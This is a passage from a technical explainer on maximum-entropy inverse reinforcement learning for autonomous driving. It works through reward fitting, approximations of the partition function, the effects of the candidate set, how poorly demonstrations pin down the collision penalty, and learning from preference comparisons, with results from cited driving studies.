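Both features are costs, so the reward is minus their weighted sum. The gradient is then the predicted features minus the demonstrated ones. At zero weights the three candidates are equally likely, so the predicted delay is (3 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.333 and the predicted closeness is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0)/3 = 0.567. Subtracting B's features gives a gradient of (0.333, 0.067), and a step of size 1 sets the weights to these values.

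B is slightly more likely than before, but C has become more likely than B. Delay varies over a wider range than closeness, so its weight grew faster, which favored C because C has no delay. The next gradient corrects this, since the predicted delay has fallen to 0.895, below B's, and the predicted closeness has risen to 0.680, above B's. The gradient is (−0.105, 0.180), which lowers the delay weight to 0.228 and raises the closeness weight to 0.247.

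Further steps keep raising the probability of B without ever converging. B has the lowest cost whenever the closeness weight is between 2 and about 6.7 times the delay weight, and scaling up any weights in this range improves the fit. For example, a delay weight of 1 and a closeness weight of 4 give B a probability of 55%, while weights of 10 and 40 express the same priorities but give it more than 99.9%. Matching B's features exactly would require a probability of 100%, which no finite weights can produce. If the driver had met the same scene several times and occasionally chosen A and C, the average features would lie between those of the three candidates, and finite weights could match them.

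The usual remedy is regularization, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights, the fitted weights in the example are about 1.4 and 4.4, and B's probability is 59%. A weaker penalty would make the same driver look more decisive. Designers usually choose the penalty's strength by checking which value best predicts recorded driving.

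Collisions cause the same problem on a larger scale. Recordings of ordinary driving almost never contain one, while some of the alternative trajectories do, so fitting the data always pushes the collision penalty higher. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) set the weight for collisions, the event that matters most, to −10 by hand because they found that this predicted driving better than learning the weight.

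### Ways round the partition function

The example had three candidates, but a real car could follow infinitely many trajectories, and the partition function includes them all. On a small grid, an algorithm can compute the probabilities exactly by working backwards from the end of the drive. That approach fails for cars because the grid becomes too large. Tracking the position, speed and heading of the car and the position of one neighbour takes six numbers, and a grid with 100 steps for each has a trillion cells.

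Levine and Koltun's method from 2012 considers only trajectories close to the demonstration. It approximates the reward there with a quadratic function, using the slope $g$ and the curvature matrix $H$ of the reward at the recorded trajectory. The sum over all trajectories then becomes an integral with a known solution, and for a trajectory described by $n$ numbers the log-likelihood is

$$\log P(\tau_d) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det(-H) - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi$$

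The first term is highest when the slope is zero, so that no small change to the trajectory would improve it. The second term is higher when the reward falls steeply on all sides. The algorithm therefore searches for weights that put the demonstration at a sharp peak of the reward. It has to invert the curvature matrix repeatedly, which is slow for long trajectories. It also learns little from a driver's choice to stay in lane instead of overtaking, because overtaking is far from the recorded trajectory.

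Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard took a different route in 2015, when they learned the styles of individual drivers from demonstrations on a highway. They represented each trajectory as a smooth curve, found the best curve under the current weights, and used its features in place of the average over all trajectories. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla L(w) \approx \sum_d \left[\, f(\tau_d) - f(\tau^*_d) \,\right]$$

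where $\tau^*_d$ is the best trajectory in that scene. In the cyclist example, learning would stop as soon as B had the lowest cost, by however small a margin. The method has to solve a new optimization problem for every demonstration each time the weights change. It also treats the driver as having one sensible option, though on a highway both staying put and changing lanes may be reasonable.

The third approach generates a limited set of candidate trajectories for each scene and sums over them. This suits planners that already score candidates, and the algorithm needs to compute each candidate's features only once.

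*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compared all three on recordings from American roundabouts. It used 113 drives with no other car involved and 233 in which one car merged in front of or behind another. It also tested guided cost learning, which replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and trains a policy to supply the samples. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for driving alone and the second is for merging. The error is the average distance between the predicted path and the one the human drove.

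| Method | Training time (minutes) | Error at the same site (m) | Error at a new site (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled candidates | 6 / 5 | 0.21 / 0.066 | 0.74 / 0.072 |
| Local quadratic approximation | 60 / 90 | 0.23 / 0.14 | 0.90 / 0.16 |
| Best trajectory only | 1,800 / 1,260 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.89 / 0.17 |
| Guided cost learning | 40 / 30 | 3.73 / 1.53 | 46.70 / 4.69 |

For driving alone, the quadratic approximation was almost as accurate as sampling, and the main benefit of sampling was speed. For merging, where a driver may go first or give way, sampling halved the error, as expected if the other two methods miss alternatives far from the recorded or best trajectory. Sampling also gave the human trajectories the highest likelihood, but this is weaker evidence because Wu and colleagues computed every method's likelihood against candidates from their own sampler.

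### How the candidates change the answer

Sampling takes little compute, but it makes the learned weights depend on which candidates the sampler produces, even when the driver's choice stays the same. In the cyclist example, if the sampler leaves out A, the driver appears to have chosen the slower of two options, and the first gradient step makes the weight on delay negative, as though the driver preferred to wait. If the sampler instead produces two near-identical copies of C, the first step leaves the delay weight at zero and raises the closeness weight to 0.175 rather than 0.067.

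Wu and colleagues dealt with duplicates by dividing the range of feature values into bins and resampling so that each bin held roughly the same number of candidates. In driving alone, this reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging, it increased the likelihood of the human trajectories but also increased the error slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres.

Missing candidates are harder to correct for. Wu and colleagues built their sampler to generate only paths that avoid collisions, which saves computation. In their merging data, the learned weight on distance to the other car was 0.007, against 1 for acceleration along the road. The distance weight is probably low because there were no dangerous candidates for drivers to reject, not because drivers hardly care how close they come to another car. Without those candidates, little could be learned about how much drivers dislike danger.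 A planner that used these weights might choose badly if its candidates included dangerous paths.

The demonstration also has to resemble the candidate trajectories. Huang and colleagues generated the candidates as smooth polynomial curves, but the recorded positions were noisy, so the human drives had far more jerk than any candidate. A reward fitted to that data would have tended to favor high jerk. They therefore replaced each recording with a smooth curve that had the same start and end. This fixed the problem but removed any information about how smoothly people drive within each five-second segment.

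Finally, the sampler needs a model of how other traffic would have responded to manoeuvres the driver never made. Huang and colleagues had the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths but brake if the simulated car came too close. Removing this reaction made the reward fit its training data slightly better but predict new scenes worse. For a reward shared by all drivers, the test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres. Without the reaction, cutting in ahead of another car often ends in a simulated crash, so a manoeuvre that real drivers can make looks impossible.

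### Learned weights against an expert's

In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) tested whether learning could improve on an expert's tuning. They worked at Volkswagen with a prototype car whose planner generated about 4,000 trajectories per planning cycle and scored them on 12 features, including acceleration, jerk and distance from the lane centre and kerb. They recorded human drives on straight and curving roads, with the car's detection of other road users switched off. Because a human drive never exactly matches a trajectory from the planner, they used the closest planner trajectories as the demonstrations.

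A planning expert had tuned one set of weights for general driving. The researchers learned separate weights for straight and curving roads, starting from either the expert's weights or random ones. They then replayed test drives and measured how far the planner's choice was from the human's. Starting from the expert's weights, learning reduced the average distance by 22% on straight roads and 4% on curves. Starting from random weights, it reduced the distance by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curves. The distance also varied less from one planning cycle to the next.

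The comparison favours the learned weights in two ways. The algorithm trains roughly for closeness to a human drive, whereas the expert may have been aiming for something else, such as comfort. The expert also had to cover both kinds of road with a single set of weights. Given these advantages, a 4% improvement on curves is small. The result does show that learning can match an expert on simple scenes without an expert tuning the weights. Rosbach and colleagues needed to supply only the features and some remaining settings. The starting weights still affected the result, because the planner discards low-scoring trajectories as it searches. Starting from the expert's weights rather than random ones brought the closest trajectories 7% nearer to the human drive.

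*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison on recordings of city traffic released by Waymo. Learned weights also produced trajectories closer to the recorded ones than hand-tuned weights did. An older maximum-margin method nearly matched maximum-entropy IRL, which suggests that learning from data mattered more than the choice of method.

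The demonstrations in that study came only from the Waymo vehicle in each scene, because the researchers considered its driving free of aggressive and unsafe behaviour. This is a practical way to get better demonstrations, but Waymo's software may have done some of the "human" driving, in which case the learned reward would partly recover Waymo's own design.

### One reward for everyone or one for each driver

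Huang and colleagues measured how much less accurate a reward is when it is fitted to many drivers rather than one. They used recordings of morning rush-hour traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 and picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes. They cut each vehicle's drive into 50 five-second clips, learned a reward for that driver from 35 of them, and tested it on the other 15. They also fitted one shared reward to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. For every clip, the planner considered about 30 candidate trajectories, each with one of up to 11 target speeds and one of up to three lanes.

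The researchers took the three most probable candidates and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's true position after five seconds. The average was 2.07 metres with individual rewards and 2.68 metres with the shared one. A standard rule-based model of car-following and lane changes was off by 4.50 metres, and a constant-speed prediction was off by 4.99 metres. The researchers scored the learned rewards on the best of three predictions for each clip but the rule-based model on only one, which exaggerates the difference between them.

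The gap between individual and shared rewards is probably too large as well. Each vehicle spent 50 to 70 seconds on the stretch, and 50 five-second clips add up to 250 seconds, so the clips must overlap. If they were split at random, most test clips would share some seconds with training clips from the same driver. For at least 80 of the 100 vehicles, the shared reward was tested without such overlap. A fairer test would fit a driver's reward to one trip and use it to predict another trip by the same driver.

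Individual rewards also depended more on accurate knowledge of other traffic. The main test used the recorded movements of surrounding cars, which a car on the road cannot know in advance. When the researchers replaced these with a forecast, the error with individual rewards rose to 2.32 metres, while the error with the shared reward rose less, to 2.72 metres. The researchers think this is because most drivers put heavy weights on the risk of being too close to the cars ahead and behind, and a poor forecast gets those distances wrong. A company would therefore still gain from individual rewards in practice, but less than the main test suggests.

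Many passengers prefer a calmer driving style than their own, so a reward fitted to one driver may be more useful for predicting what that driver will do next than for deciding how to drive them around.

### Replacing the weighted sum with a network

A weighted sum treats each extra unit of a feature as equally valuable. This is wrong for following distance, where increasing the gap from half a second to one second matters much more than increasing it from three seconds to three and a half. Engineers usually correct for this by hand. Huang and colleagues used the feature $e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the time gap to the car ahead in seconds, so the first change counts about 12 times as much as the second. The exponential shape is a guess, and the algorithm learns only the feature's weight.

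*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2015 paper that introduced the deep version of the method, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. The network can learn such curves from data, and it can also learn that one feature changes the importance of another, for instance that a gap matters more on a wet road. The exponential formula stays the same. If $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters, the gradient for one demonstration is

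$$\nabla_\phi \log P(\tau_d) = \nabla_\phi R_\phi(\tau_d) - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, \nabla_\phi R_\phi(\tau)$$

Training raises the score of the driver's trajectory and lowers the scores of the alternatives, most of all those to which the network currently assigns high probability. When the reward is a weighted sum, $\nabla R$ is the list of features, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When the reward is a network, the log-likelihood is no longer concave, so different training runs can end with different rewards. Motional trained the scoring model of its Las Vegas planner, described earlier, this way.

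How much a network helps depends on the amount of data. Guided cost learning did very badly in the roundabout tests, where it was trained on only 80 drives or 150 pairs, and its error at a new site reached almost 47 metres. Rawat and Rust describe a route-choice model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, trained on 110 million trips, which improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Choosing a route is a different problem from choosing a trajectory, but the result shows that the method can use that much data.

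On the Waymo recordings, with about 10,500 training examples, a network and a weighted sum performed almost equally. The driver's trajectory was among the top three candidates in 69.9% of test scenes with the weighted sum and 68.6% with the network. The difference is about 29 of 2,246 scenes, too few to prefer either. The network worked directly from the planned and predicted trajectories, without hand-made features. Huang and colleagues still preferred the weighted sum because people can interpret it.

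In the highway study, the learned reward gave one driver a nearly 75% probability of overtaking on the right. This was because the driver's weights favored speed over comfort and penalized forcing other cars to brake, and moving left would have made a car behind in that lane slow down. An engineer who disagreed with that choice could see which weight to change. A network might have produced the same 75%, but the engineer would have had to alter the inputs one at a time to find out what mattered, and could not have corrected the fault by changing a single number.

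Readable weights can still mislead. The tiny weight on distance in the roundabout data may mostly reflect the candidates rather than the drivers. A weighted sum makes such an oddity easier to notice, but someone still has to work out its cause.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Each time the reward's weights change during training, a standard algorithm has to plan again to work out how a driver would behave. Much of the recent work tries to avoid this repeated planning. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that removes this inner loop and runs up to a thousand times faster on economic problems, even when the reward is a neural network.

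Other methods do not need an explicit model of how the surroundings respond. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) estimate the long-run consequences of actions directly from recorded sequences of events. Kang and colleagues (2025) do something similar with two neural networks, and prove that their training reaches the best solution under certain assumptions. Avoiding an explicit model could help with driving, where the highway results depended on how the simulated traffic reacted. However, the method of Kang and colleagues requires the reward of one action to be known in advance in every situation. In one of the survey's examples, a reader of serial fiction, that action is to stop reading. A car in moving traffic has no obvious equivalent, since even braking to a stop can be dangerous.

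The methods described so far produce a single set of weights, even when the demonstrations are few or would fit other weights just as well. The method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) produces a probability distribution over rewards, which a planner could use to detect where the reward is uncertain. It keeps the exponential choice rule but applies it to individual actions, so the denominator covers the few actions available at each moment instead of every possible trajectory.

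The method learns the long-run value of each action first and works out the reward from that. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, then

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is a number just below one that discounts the future. Going from values to rewards takes one subtraction, while going from rewards to values means solving the whole planning problem.

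Bajgar and colleagues checked the distribution on 100 small grid worlds in which they knew the true reward. Their 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier method of the same kind. In a highway simulator, their method needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to match the expert, and its results varied less between runs. But all the methods matched the expert after three demonstrations, so the simulator was not a demanding test.

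The safety benefit is less certain. In principle, a planner given a set of plausible rewards can choose a trajectory that is acceptable under nearly all of them. The researchers tested this in the grid worlds by training a cautious policy to do well in the worst 10% of cases. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100 under the true reward, the cautious policy scored 49.7 in those worst cases and the ordinary policy scored 49.0, a difference well within the margin of error. The cautious policy's average score across all plausible rewards was 90, compared with 106 for the ordinary policy.

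## What demonstrations leave undetermined

The weights that maximum-entropy IRL learns may not reflect what the driver wants, because other weights may fit the same driving equally well. Bajgar and colleagues point out that this stays true however many demonstrations the algorithm has. More demonstrations reduce random error, but they cannot distinguish between two rewards that predict identical behaviour.

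### Rewards that predict the same driving

Maximum-entropy IRL excludes the all-zero reward, because a driver with no preferences would choose at random and real drivers don't. But it cannot identify a reward term that adds the same amount to every candidate in a scene. If a reward subtracts five points for rain, every candidate on a wet day loses five points and their probabilities stay the same, so we cannot tell from any recording whether the driver dislikes rain.

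Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. Fitting by likelihood does determine a scale, but only under an assumption about how consistently people follow their own preferences. Wu and colleagues make a trajectory's probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $\beta$ measures that consistency, and set $\beta$ to 1. Only the product of $\beta$ and the weights affects the fit, so the fit can't distinguish a careless driver with strong preferences from a careful driver with weak ones.

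The scale of the learned weights matters once an engineer adds a term by hand. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 for every driver and learned the other weights separately for each. Consistent drivers get larger learned weights than erratic ones, so a crash counts for less relative to speed and comfort in a consistent driver's reward than in an erratic driver's.

Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each situation a number, and change the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

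$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this change never affects which policy is best. Suppose $\Phi$ is 3 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The car gains three points when it moves left and loses them when it moves back, so overtaking and returning earns the same total as before. An engineer reading this reward would infer a strong preference for moving left that the driver may not have.

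The cancellation depends on where the trajectory ends. A planner that compares five-second candidates would give three extra points to any candidate that ended in the left lane, and recorded choices could show that this bonus was wrong. Shaping is therefore mainly a problem for the long-run rewards used in reinforcement learning.

This ambiguity becomes dangerous when the reward depends on the action and not on the result. Suppose $\Phi$ is 3 when the car is standing at a stop line. On a dry road, braking always stops the car at the line, so a reward that gives three points for braking and subtracts them when the car pulls away fits the data perfectly. On ice, the car slides over the line but still receives the three points, which might make braking score higher than steering clear.

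Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out the full extent of this ambiguity in 2021. They assumed that an observer knows exactly how likely the driver is to take each action in each situation, what each action leads to, how much the driver discounts the future and how randomly the driver chooses. Every reward that fits then has the form

$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

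where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability of the action and $V$ can be any function at all. Even perfect knowledge of the driver's behaviour leaves one free number for every situation. If the observer also watches the same driver, with the same reward, in a second environment where actions have sufficiently different effects, only a single constant remains unknown. A second discount factor can do the same job.

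Kim and colleagues, also in 2021, studied deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the reward of a maximum-entropy driver, and an efficient way to test whether those conditions hold. Traffic is not deterministic, so an engineer could apply the test only to a simplified model of it.

Skalse and colleagues compared several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories, and assumed an unlimited amount of each. If the demonstrator follows the exponential choice rule, the remaining ambiguity about the reward does not affect which policy is best in the original environment, but it can once the environment changes.

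Most driving rewards are weighted sums of perhaps a dozen features, and few shaping functions can be written as such a sum. Choosing features by hand therefore removes much of the ambiguity that these theorems allow, but it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, which may be wrong.

### The weight on a collision

For safety, the most important number in the reward is the weight on a collision, and recordings of ordinary driving cannot supply it.

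The demonstrations contain no collisions. If no candidate collides either, the predicted number of collisions is also zero, so the gradient for the collision weight is zero. The weight then stays at its initial value, or shrinks to zero if training includes a penalty on large weights (a regularizer).

Wu and colleagues use a reward with no collision term. They argue that sampling only collision-free paths builds in the safety constraint that the drivers were obeying. That is reasonable for describing drivers, but a planner could use the weights safely only if it filtered out colliding paths at least as strictly as the sampler did.

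Now suppose that each scene has $m$ safe candidates and $k$ that collide, all otherwise equally good, and that a collision costs $c$ points. The driver always picks a safe one. The log-likelihood of each choice and its slope are

$$\log P = -\log\left(m + k e^{-c}\right), \qquad \frac{d \log P}{dc} = \frac{k e^{-c}}{m + k e^{-c}}$$

The slope is the predicted chance of a crash, which is positive for every value of the penalty $c$, so a larger penalty always fits better. Only the regularizer keeps $c$ from growing without limit. With $N$ scenes and a regularizer of $\lambda c^2$, the fitted $c$ is the value at which $N$ times the slope equals $2\lambda c$.

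The table gives the result for 35 scenes with 30 candidates each, about what Huang and colleagues had for each driver. The three values of $\lambda$ are the ones they tried when tuning their method.

| Colliding candidates per scene | Collision penalty at λ = 0.1 | At λ = 0.01 | At λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 30 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 3 of 30 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 15 of 30 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 7.7 |

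The driver behaves identically in every cell and never crashes, yet the penalty ranges from 0 to 7.7. More data of the same kind doesn't determine the penalty. Using ten times as many scenes has the same effect as making the regularizer ten times weaker, so with three colliding candidates and $\lambda$ at 0.01, the penalty would rise from 3.9 to 5.8.

Huang and colleagues avoided this drift by fixing the weight at −10, but even that penalty looks too small if it is meant to describe people. With three colliding candidates out of 30, the exponential rule implies a crash about once in 200,000 choices, or every 275 hours at five seconds per choice. Many people drive for about that long in a year without crashing. An engineer could raise the penalty until the predicted crash rate matched accident statistics. The resulting penalty would still depend on the candidates, and a crash rate reflects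 skill and luck as well as how much people mind crashing.

### Reasons missing from the recording

A recording shows how a car moved but often not why. Suppose a driver regularly passes a parked van. On 80% of passes the road is empty, and the driver slows on 5% of those. On the other 20% a pedestrian is waiting by the van, visible to the driver but missing from the data, and the driver slows on 95% of those. Overall, the driver slows on 23% of passes.

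An algorithm whose features leave out the pedestrian has to fit the 23% of cases in which the driver slows using the features it has. It estimates that keeping speed scores 1.2 points higher than slowing, when the driver's true advantage for keeping speed on an empty road is 2.9, so the driver appears to have a mild preference for going slowly. The learned reward is also wrong when a pedestrian is present, because keeping speed still scores higher and a planner that always picks the highest-scoring action would not slow down.

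Researchers often assume this problem away. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019) describes a car that uses other drivers' behaviour as evidence about its surroundings. To do this, the car needs to know those drivers' costs, which it learns with IRL on the assumption that the demonstrators perceive the scene without uncertainty.

Differences in skill can also be mistaken for differences in preference. Suppose two drivers both want half a second to spare if the car ahead brakes. One reacts in 0.7 seconds and leaves a gap of 1.2 seconds, while the other reacts in 1.3 seconds and leaves 1.8. Their preferences are the same, but an algorithm that measures only the gap will infer that the quicker driver cares less about distance. If an automated car that takes a full second to react copies the shorter gap, it will have only 0.2 seconds to spare.

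Adding a missing feature can help if someone thinks of it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) tested whether drivers consider the inconvenience they cause others. It fitted a cost function to 100 lane changes on a Californian interstate, with and without a term for courtesy, and tested both versions on 53 more. The version with the courtesy term reproduced the human driving better. Without that term, an algorithm has to attribute a driver's restraint to something else, such as comfort or a dislike of speed. But no recording contains a driver's reaction time or what the driver could see, so a better list of features would not solve the problems with the van or the short gap.

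### Wrong assumptions about how drivers choose

IRL also needs a model of how preferences turn into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023) examined what happens when that model is wrong. If the model follows the exponential rule but has the wrong value for how randomly people choose, the damage is small, because the error mostly rescales the reward. If it has the wrong discount factor or wrongly predicts the effects of actions, the learned reward can rank policies in the wrong order.

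A driver approaching a queue can ease off now, with a penalty of one point for lost time, or brake hard four seconds later, with a penalty of three. A driver who discounts the future by 30% a second values the later penalty at only 0.72 points and so brakes late. An algorithm that assumes no discounting would infer that this driver's penalty for hard braking is less than one point, when the driver actually dislikes it three times as much as the delay. The planner would then copy the driver's poor planning as though it were a preference.

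In 2020, Naumann and colleagues studied how well common cost functions explain human driving. They reviewed the functions in use, set out the conditions recordings must meet to be usable for IRL, and learned weights from human drives in three kinds of scene.

A standard reward function did badly in a later test. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt a well-known driver model whose reward has four features: preferred speed, lane-keeping, staying on the road and avoiding other cars. They fitted it separately to each of 5,581 lane changes that drones had filmed on German motorways. They left out moves to the right, because German drivers must keep right when they can and the reward had no feature for that rule.

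The fit failed for 2,302 of the drives, or 41%. In nearly all of these, the algorithm was moving towards rewarding departures from the driver's preferred speed. The researchers had defined that speed as the highest the driver reached in the recording. A driver held up behind a lorry would spend most of the clip below it, and an algorithm could easily infer from this that the driver preferred to go slower. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that preventing the feature's weight from taking the wrong sign might have avoided the failures. That constraint would not have made the feature describe what drivers want any more accurately.

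They then ran each of the 3,279 successfully fitted models in the scene it had learned from, giving it the other cars' exact future movements.

| What the fitted model did | Share of models | Share of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 15.0% | 0% |

The models that changed lanes did so later than the humans, with less time before they would have hit the car ahead. The models that stayed behind it tended to tailgate.

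The reward is probably not the only cause of the failures. The model planned just a fifth of a second ahead, about six metres at the average speed, so it may have detected many crashes too late. The fitting method also considered only small changes to the recorded path, where there were no crashes to learn from. Still, the weights came from people who had all changed lane safely, and with those weights the model crashed or left the road more than 40% of the time in the same scenes. The average distance from the human path, a common measure of success, could hide these failures because, as Siebinga and colleagues note, a car that hits its neighbour may be only slightly to one side of where the human drove.

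### More environments, more drivers and distributions over rewards

If two sufficiently different environments determine the reward, one remedy is to record the same people in more environments, such as on dry roads and on snow. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the algorithm choose the environments. The algorithm first cycles through all of them to estimate the reward roughly, then requests each new demonstration in the environment expected to reveal the most about what is still uncertain.

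This was tested on small artificial problems with 20 situations and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives each method's loss in the worst of those environments, and a lower loss is better. In one test, the ten training environments all differed to a similar degree. In the other, some were near-duplicates and some were very unusual.

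| Method | Loss after evenly varied training | Loss after unevenly varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in actively chosen environments, without the initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward learned in all ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Variety among the available environments mattered most, and actively choosing which to use helped a lot only when they were varied. With a single training environment, the learned reward did worse than copying the demonstrated actions, as the bottom two rows show. This counts against the main argument for IRL, that a reward transfers to new environments better than copied actions do. The test was hard because each state had its own free reward parameter, with no hand-designed features linking the states. A driving reward with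 a few sensible features should transfer better.

The method cannot learn aspects of the reward that none of its training environments reveal. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and the other depends on these unrevealed aspects, so more demonstrations cannot reduce it. The value of avoiding a crash is likely to be one of these aspects, because a company can't arrange real roads so that drivers must weigh a collision against something else. It could do so in a simulator, which Villin and colleagues mention as a cheap way to vary road conditions. But Siebinga and colleagues warn that people in simplified simulators have no sense of real risk, so the drivers' choices would show only how much they mind a simulated crash.

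The approach also requires the reward to be the same in every environment. *Driving Style Encoder* (2019) reports that linear rewards tuned by hand do not generalise across driving situations, and proposes adapting the reward to each one. If drivers' weights differ between a motorway and a school street, pooling demonstrations from both violates the assumption the theorem depends on. If the weights change only because a feature is missing, someone has to find that feature before pooling the demonstrations.

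Recording more drivers doesn't solve this, because drivers differ. If the recordings from snow come mostly from cautious drivers and those from dry roads mostly from bold ones, an algorithm that assumes a shared reward will attribute the difference between drivers to the weather. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) drop the shared reward and learn a distribution of cost functions. This distribution captured the variety in real driving better, and the styles extracted from it matched those that people saw in a user study. It describes how drivers vary, but a planner also needs an estimate of how uncertain the reward is for any one driver.

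Bayesian IRL addresses that uncertainty by starting with a prior, a distribution over rewards chosen before seeing any data, and updating it to a posterior. The posterior shows how little the demonstrations reveal about the collision weight. If no candidate collides and the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. If some collide, the data rule out small penalties but leave the large ones about as plausible, relative to each other, as they were under the prior. The regularizer in the collision example also acts as a prior. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.01 amounts to assuming that the weight follows a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 7. A Bayesian method makes this assumption explicit but doesn't remove the need to choose one.

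Bajgar and colleagues note that their posterior is trained only on situations in the data, although uncertainty is most useful in situations the expert never reached. They recommend also training on other situations, for instance from trial runs of the learned policy. For a car, this would mean adding simulated near-misses and crashes, which could at least keep the model from being confident about them by accident.

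### When the ambiguity does no harm

A planner can choose a good trajectory without knowing the true reward if every reward that fits the demonstrations picks that same trajectory. This argument is strong for routine driving. On a clear road with a slow lorry ahead, nearly any reward weights that fit human driving will either keep the car in its lane at a sensible distance or have it pass with ample room. Abbeel and Ng's argument for matching features also relies on the planner not needing the true reward.

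The reply fails when the planner has options that the fit never considered. Suppose that, before the collision penalty is applied, a candidate that clips a cyclist scores five points more than the best safe one. With a penalty of 3.0 the planner hits the cyclist, and with 7.7 it doesn't, yet both penalties were learned from the same safe driver. The reply also fails when actions have new effects, as on the icy road. It fails again when RL searches millions of behaviours for the one that scores highest, because two rewards can match on everything people do and still give different scores to behaviour nobody has tried.

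Before the car drives, a team can check for some of this ambiguity by fitting the reward several times with different candidate sets and regularizers, running the planner with each version, and looking for scenes where the chosen trajectories differ. Agreement would be only weak reassurance, because all the versions share the same features and driver model, and none includes a pedestrian who is missing from the data.

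## Learning a reward by asking people to compare trajectories

In ordinary driving, people almost never have to choose between a collision and something else. A researcher can create that choice by showing someone two short simulated drives, one that ends in a crash and one that leaves the road, and asking which is better.

Studies that use such preference queries mostly follow the same loop. Software generates two trajectories that start from the same position in the same traffic. A person watches both and picks one. An algorithm then updates its estimate of the reward weights and uses the new estimate to choose the next pair.

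### From an answer to a set of weights

People sometimes pick the trajectory they like less, especially when the two are close, so the algorithm needs a model of how often this happens. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid w) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

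If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A difference of one point raises it to 73%, and a difference of three points to 95%.

This is the exponential rule of maximum-entropy IRL, applied to two candidates. The denominator contains only the two trajectories being compared, so the algorithm no longer has to estimate what else a driver could have done. But as with demonstrations, any reward term that adds the same amount to both trajectories cancels out.

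The algorithm starts with a prior belief about the weights and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid w)\, p(w)$$

Suppose a passenger is either cautious or hurried, and the algorithm considers the two equally likely. It shows drive A, which leaves a wide gap and arrives later, and drive B, which leaves a short gap. Under the cautious weights, A scores 2.2 points more than B, so a cautious passenger picks A with probability 0.9. Under the hurried weights A scores 2.2 points less, and the probability is 0.1. If the passenger picks A, the probability that they are cautious becomes

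$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

If they also pick the cautious option in a second question with the same odds, the probability rises to 98.8%. If they pick the hurried option, it falls back to 50%, so one careless answer can cancel a correct one.

### Removing volume

A choice between two trajectories provides at most one bit of information, and a randomly chosen pair usually provides much less. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the algorithm design each question itself. They treated the possible weights as a volume. After an answer, each set of weights keeps a share of its probability equal to the chance it gave that answer, and the rest is removed. The algorithm looks for the pair that removes the most even if the person gives the less helpful answer:

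$$\max_{A,B}\ \min\left\{\, \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)],\ \ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)] \,\right\}$$

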